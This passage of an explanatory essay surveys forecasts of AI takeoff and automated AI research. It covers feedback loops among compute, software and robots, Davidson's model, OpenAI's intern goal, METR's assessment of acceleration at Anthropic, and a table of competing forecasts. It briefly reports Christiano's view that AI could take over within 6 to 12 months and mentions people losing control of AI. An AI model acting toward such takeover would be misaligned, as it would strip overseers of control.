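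An early sign would be companies having plenty of agents but too few chips to test the agents' ideas. OpenAI provided a small example in August 2026, when it restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, the chips allocated to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. According to OpenAI, work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, though this doesn't show how valuable those uses were. Outsiders could more easily see a restart driven by physical production, because it would show up in construction, electricity use and falling human hours per robot.

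### Progress follows investment

If no loop reaches a feedback strength of one, AI makes research faster, but the speedup fades unless companies keep adding chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues note that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit how much computing power companies can add.

In an extreme case, companies would stop hiring and keep their spending on chips constant. Performance per dollar would still improve by 49 percent a year, so computing power would eventually grow 1.49-fold a year. If compute has two thirds of the weight in research and the return to research is about one, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 1.3-fold a year. The combined growth would be about 1.9-fold a year, compared with ninefold when compute and efficiency both triple. A year of progress at the earlier rate would then take a little over three years, not counting any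 further help from AI.

There would be no clear takeoff in this case. AI could still surpass people, but the last stretch of progress before it did might take decades. The pace would depend largely on ordinary investment in fabs and robots, so a cut in spending should slow AI progress within a few years. The fall in chip stocks in late 2026 could provide a test. If investment slowed in 2027 and 2028 while capabilities continued to accelerate, that would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

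### Why a late physical loop still matters

Software can only improve the use of existing chips, and its improvements must eventually run out. Suppose software becomes a thousand times more efficient in one year and then stops improving. Chip production accelerates later and doubles computing power every year. After ten years of doubling, chips have also contributed a factor of a thousand. After 17 years, they have contributed a factor of about 130,000, slightly more than Forethought estimates energy captured on Earth could support. AI's total capacity would then have grown by eight factors of ten, about five of them from chips.

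The software loop could determine when AI overtakes people, while physical production could determine how large the AI economy becomes. If the software loop takes off first, far more capable AI will design the robots and factories, and the first robot doubling time could be shorter than an estimate based on today's technology.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, uses a computer model of takeoff that leaves out automated hardware research. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, thinks that including it would make takeoffs of more than five years "quite unlikely". He therefore caps each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability. Because the model may also omit steps that have to happen one after another, he sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations.

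### Davidson's model of 2023

Many of these ideas come from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which Cunningham and colleagues call an early formal model of takeoff. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them, and his central estimate was about three years.

In the model, AI needs a certain amount of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to do 20 percent of the tasks, and much more to do them all. Takeoff lasts as long as it takes to close this gap. If the gap were 10,000-fold and effective compute grew ninefold a year, takeoff would last 4.2 years. But AI that can do some tasks attracts investment and speeds up research. If progress became twice as fast halfway through, takeoff would last 3.1 years.

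Later work has changed parts of this picture. Davidson's 2025 model with Tom Houlden focuses on software and includes a limit on how far software can improve. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began simulating the training runs that developers need before they can use new methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its simulations. The group also wrote that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". It now measures takeoff from the automation of coding, since AI research could speed up well before AI does a fixed share of the tasks in the wider economy.

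### OpenAI's intern and researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, a date that has now passed, and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). These were company goals, and Altman warned that OpenAI might miss them (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).

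By March 2026 the intern had a clearer definition. It would handle tasks that take a person a few days, according to a summary of Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. The definition was nearly the same, with the intern working "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days.

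OpenAI did not loosen its criterion at the last minute, but the evidence it published doesn't fully test the claim. It reported an intervention rate for tasks of four to eight hours, where more than half of the successful ones needed human help. That rate is compatible with "under human direction", since human interns need help too, but it doesn't show how often agents finish a task of several days or how much supervision they need to do so. The claim is plausible for well-defined tasks, but outsiders cannot yet confirm it.

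The goal for 2028 is less clear. In March 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke of a "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher", as Transformer reported. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, which the intern is not required to do. But OpenAI's September announcement refers to a researcher that works under human supervision. A system that chose its own questions but needed people to approve its experiments might meet one of these descriptions but not another.

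### Clark's forecast and two surveys

On May 4, 2026, Jack Clark published a forecast that gave a probability of "60%+" that AI research with no human involvement "happens by the end of 2028". He meant a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He gave 30 percent for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If both figures are for the end of the year, they imply that a system that had not arrived by the end of 2027 would have about a 43 percent chance of arriving in 2028 (30 ÷ 70).

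Clark based his estimate on his judgment of many public benchmarks taken together. For example, the best score on a test of reproducing published research rose from about 21.5 to 95.5 percent in 15 months. He did not expect full automation in 2026, but thought that within a year or two an AI might train its successor from start to finish, probably with a model well behind the frontier. A frontier model would be harder because it costs much more and takes the work of many people. The benchmarks show that AI is quickly mastering individual research tasks, but Clark acknowledged that it is less certain how soon AI will be able to carry out the whole process.

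In a 2025 pilot survey by METR, experts gave a 20 percent chance that the rate of AI progress would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 percent.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers. Twenty-three thought that automated research might set off an intelligence explosion, and 20 called the risk "severe and urgent", according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). A researcher who thinks an explosion is possible could still expect it at almost any date.

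### How the *AI 2027* forecasts moved

The *AI 2027* forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A major reason was that the new model assumed less help from AI before coding was fully automated. News reports in January 2026 gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

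By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an *automated coder* had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

In August, the group explained a simple way to forecast this milestone. The method takes the uplift that AI gives to programmers, subtracts one so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

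Methods based on revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement reassuring, but he chose the inputs, so the three methods are not fully independent.

### The revisions of November 2026

Within days, METR's findings at Anthropic led several forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier. Anthropic's capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, measured on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR would not have been surprised if the true ratio were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

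Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it described the redactions that mattered to those conclusions. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

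In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much research labor must speed up to achieve a doubling. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithmic progress must be two to three times as fast. If labor has half the weight in research, it must then speed up by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to around ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12. If they overestimated as much as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true figure would be about 8, still close to hers.

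She adds that Anthropic would need the uplift to keep rising just to maintain its new pace. A second fast year would therefore be better evidence of strong feedback than the first. If the acceleration continues to compound, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

Cotra also reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She thinks Anthropic has already met it.

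The *AI 2027* forecasters responded on November 10 with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They calculate that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which puts the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of the forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

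Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
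| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The third method uses Anthropic's own records. In September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 percent of its model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. The remaining tasks may well be harder to automate, in which case Claude's share would grow more slowly.

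The February date is the least convincing because it comes from model runs with a speedup this large by November. In August, even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave such a speedup less than a 4 percent chance. When the forecasters also required the speedup in May to be only 1.2-fold, the date moved later. They have not determined why the model was wrong. Most of the other methods assume that a trend from one company will continue, and several rely on staff's own estimates.

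Other forecasters changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, though he would be surprised not to see at least a near-equivalent by the end of 2028 if no one slows development. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual, now sees a possibility of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months.

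### Forecasts of different events

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has forecast later dates, although in 2026 he too moved them earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives one reason. On large programming tasks that are easy to check reliably, AI could handle jobs about 20 times as long as on METR's standard tasks, whereas he had expected about 4 times. But little AI research consists of such tasks, and he thought AI's judgment was improving more slowly. He forecast when AI would reach *parity*, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* reports his probabilities as 19 percent by the end of 2027 and 30 percent by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031.

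| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An AI researcher at OpenAI | Target of March 2028 |
| METR's panel of experts | 2025 | AI progress three times as fast | 20% by 2029 |
| METR's panel of superforecasters | 2025 | AI progress three times as fast | 8% by 2029 |
| Greenblatt | 2026, before November | Parity between AI and human researchers | 30% by the end of 2028 |
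| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

Many of these forecasts could come true together. In 2028, OpenAI could have an AI researcher that works under supervision while no company has AI that can build a successor alone. A superhuman AI researcher might outperform any human team and still do better with people's help. Progress could also triple without any of these milestones if people and AI work very well together. Mowshowitz points out that some people forecast a capability, others its effects on the physical world, and others the time when people lose control. The last two could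 come long after the first, especially if robots are slow to arrive.

The real disagreements are narrower. METR asked panels of experts and superforecasters the same question, and the experts thought a tripling 2.5 times as likely. METR's later finding that one company had already reached about double its previous pace somewhat favors the experts, but neither panel predicted how fast Anthropic would be moving in 2026. Greenblatt also disagreed with Lifland's group about similar milestones, but he gave his numbers before METR's report. Mowshowitz and Lifland's group had both seen the report, and they differ mainly on whether the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is slightly below or above 50%.

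A few forecasts will soon be easy to check. Transformer reported that in March 2026 Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. By early December no company had announced full automation, and METR thought it unlikely that even Claude Mythos 5.2 could achieve it. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called that unlikely.

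A forecast that is right about the technology could also fail if developers deliberately slow down. Since August, the *AI 2027* forecasters have estimated what would happen if development went as fast as technology allowed, but companies sometimes go slower. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. A two-week pause barely affects a forecast date in 2028, but a long pause across the industry would delay the software loop while fabs already under construction continued to open. Developers would then resume with more chips, so progress could be faster after the pause.
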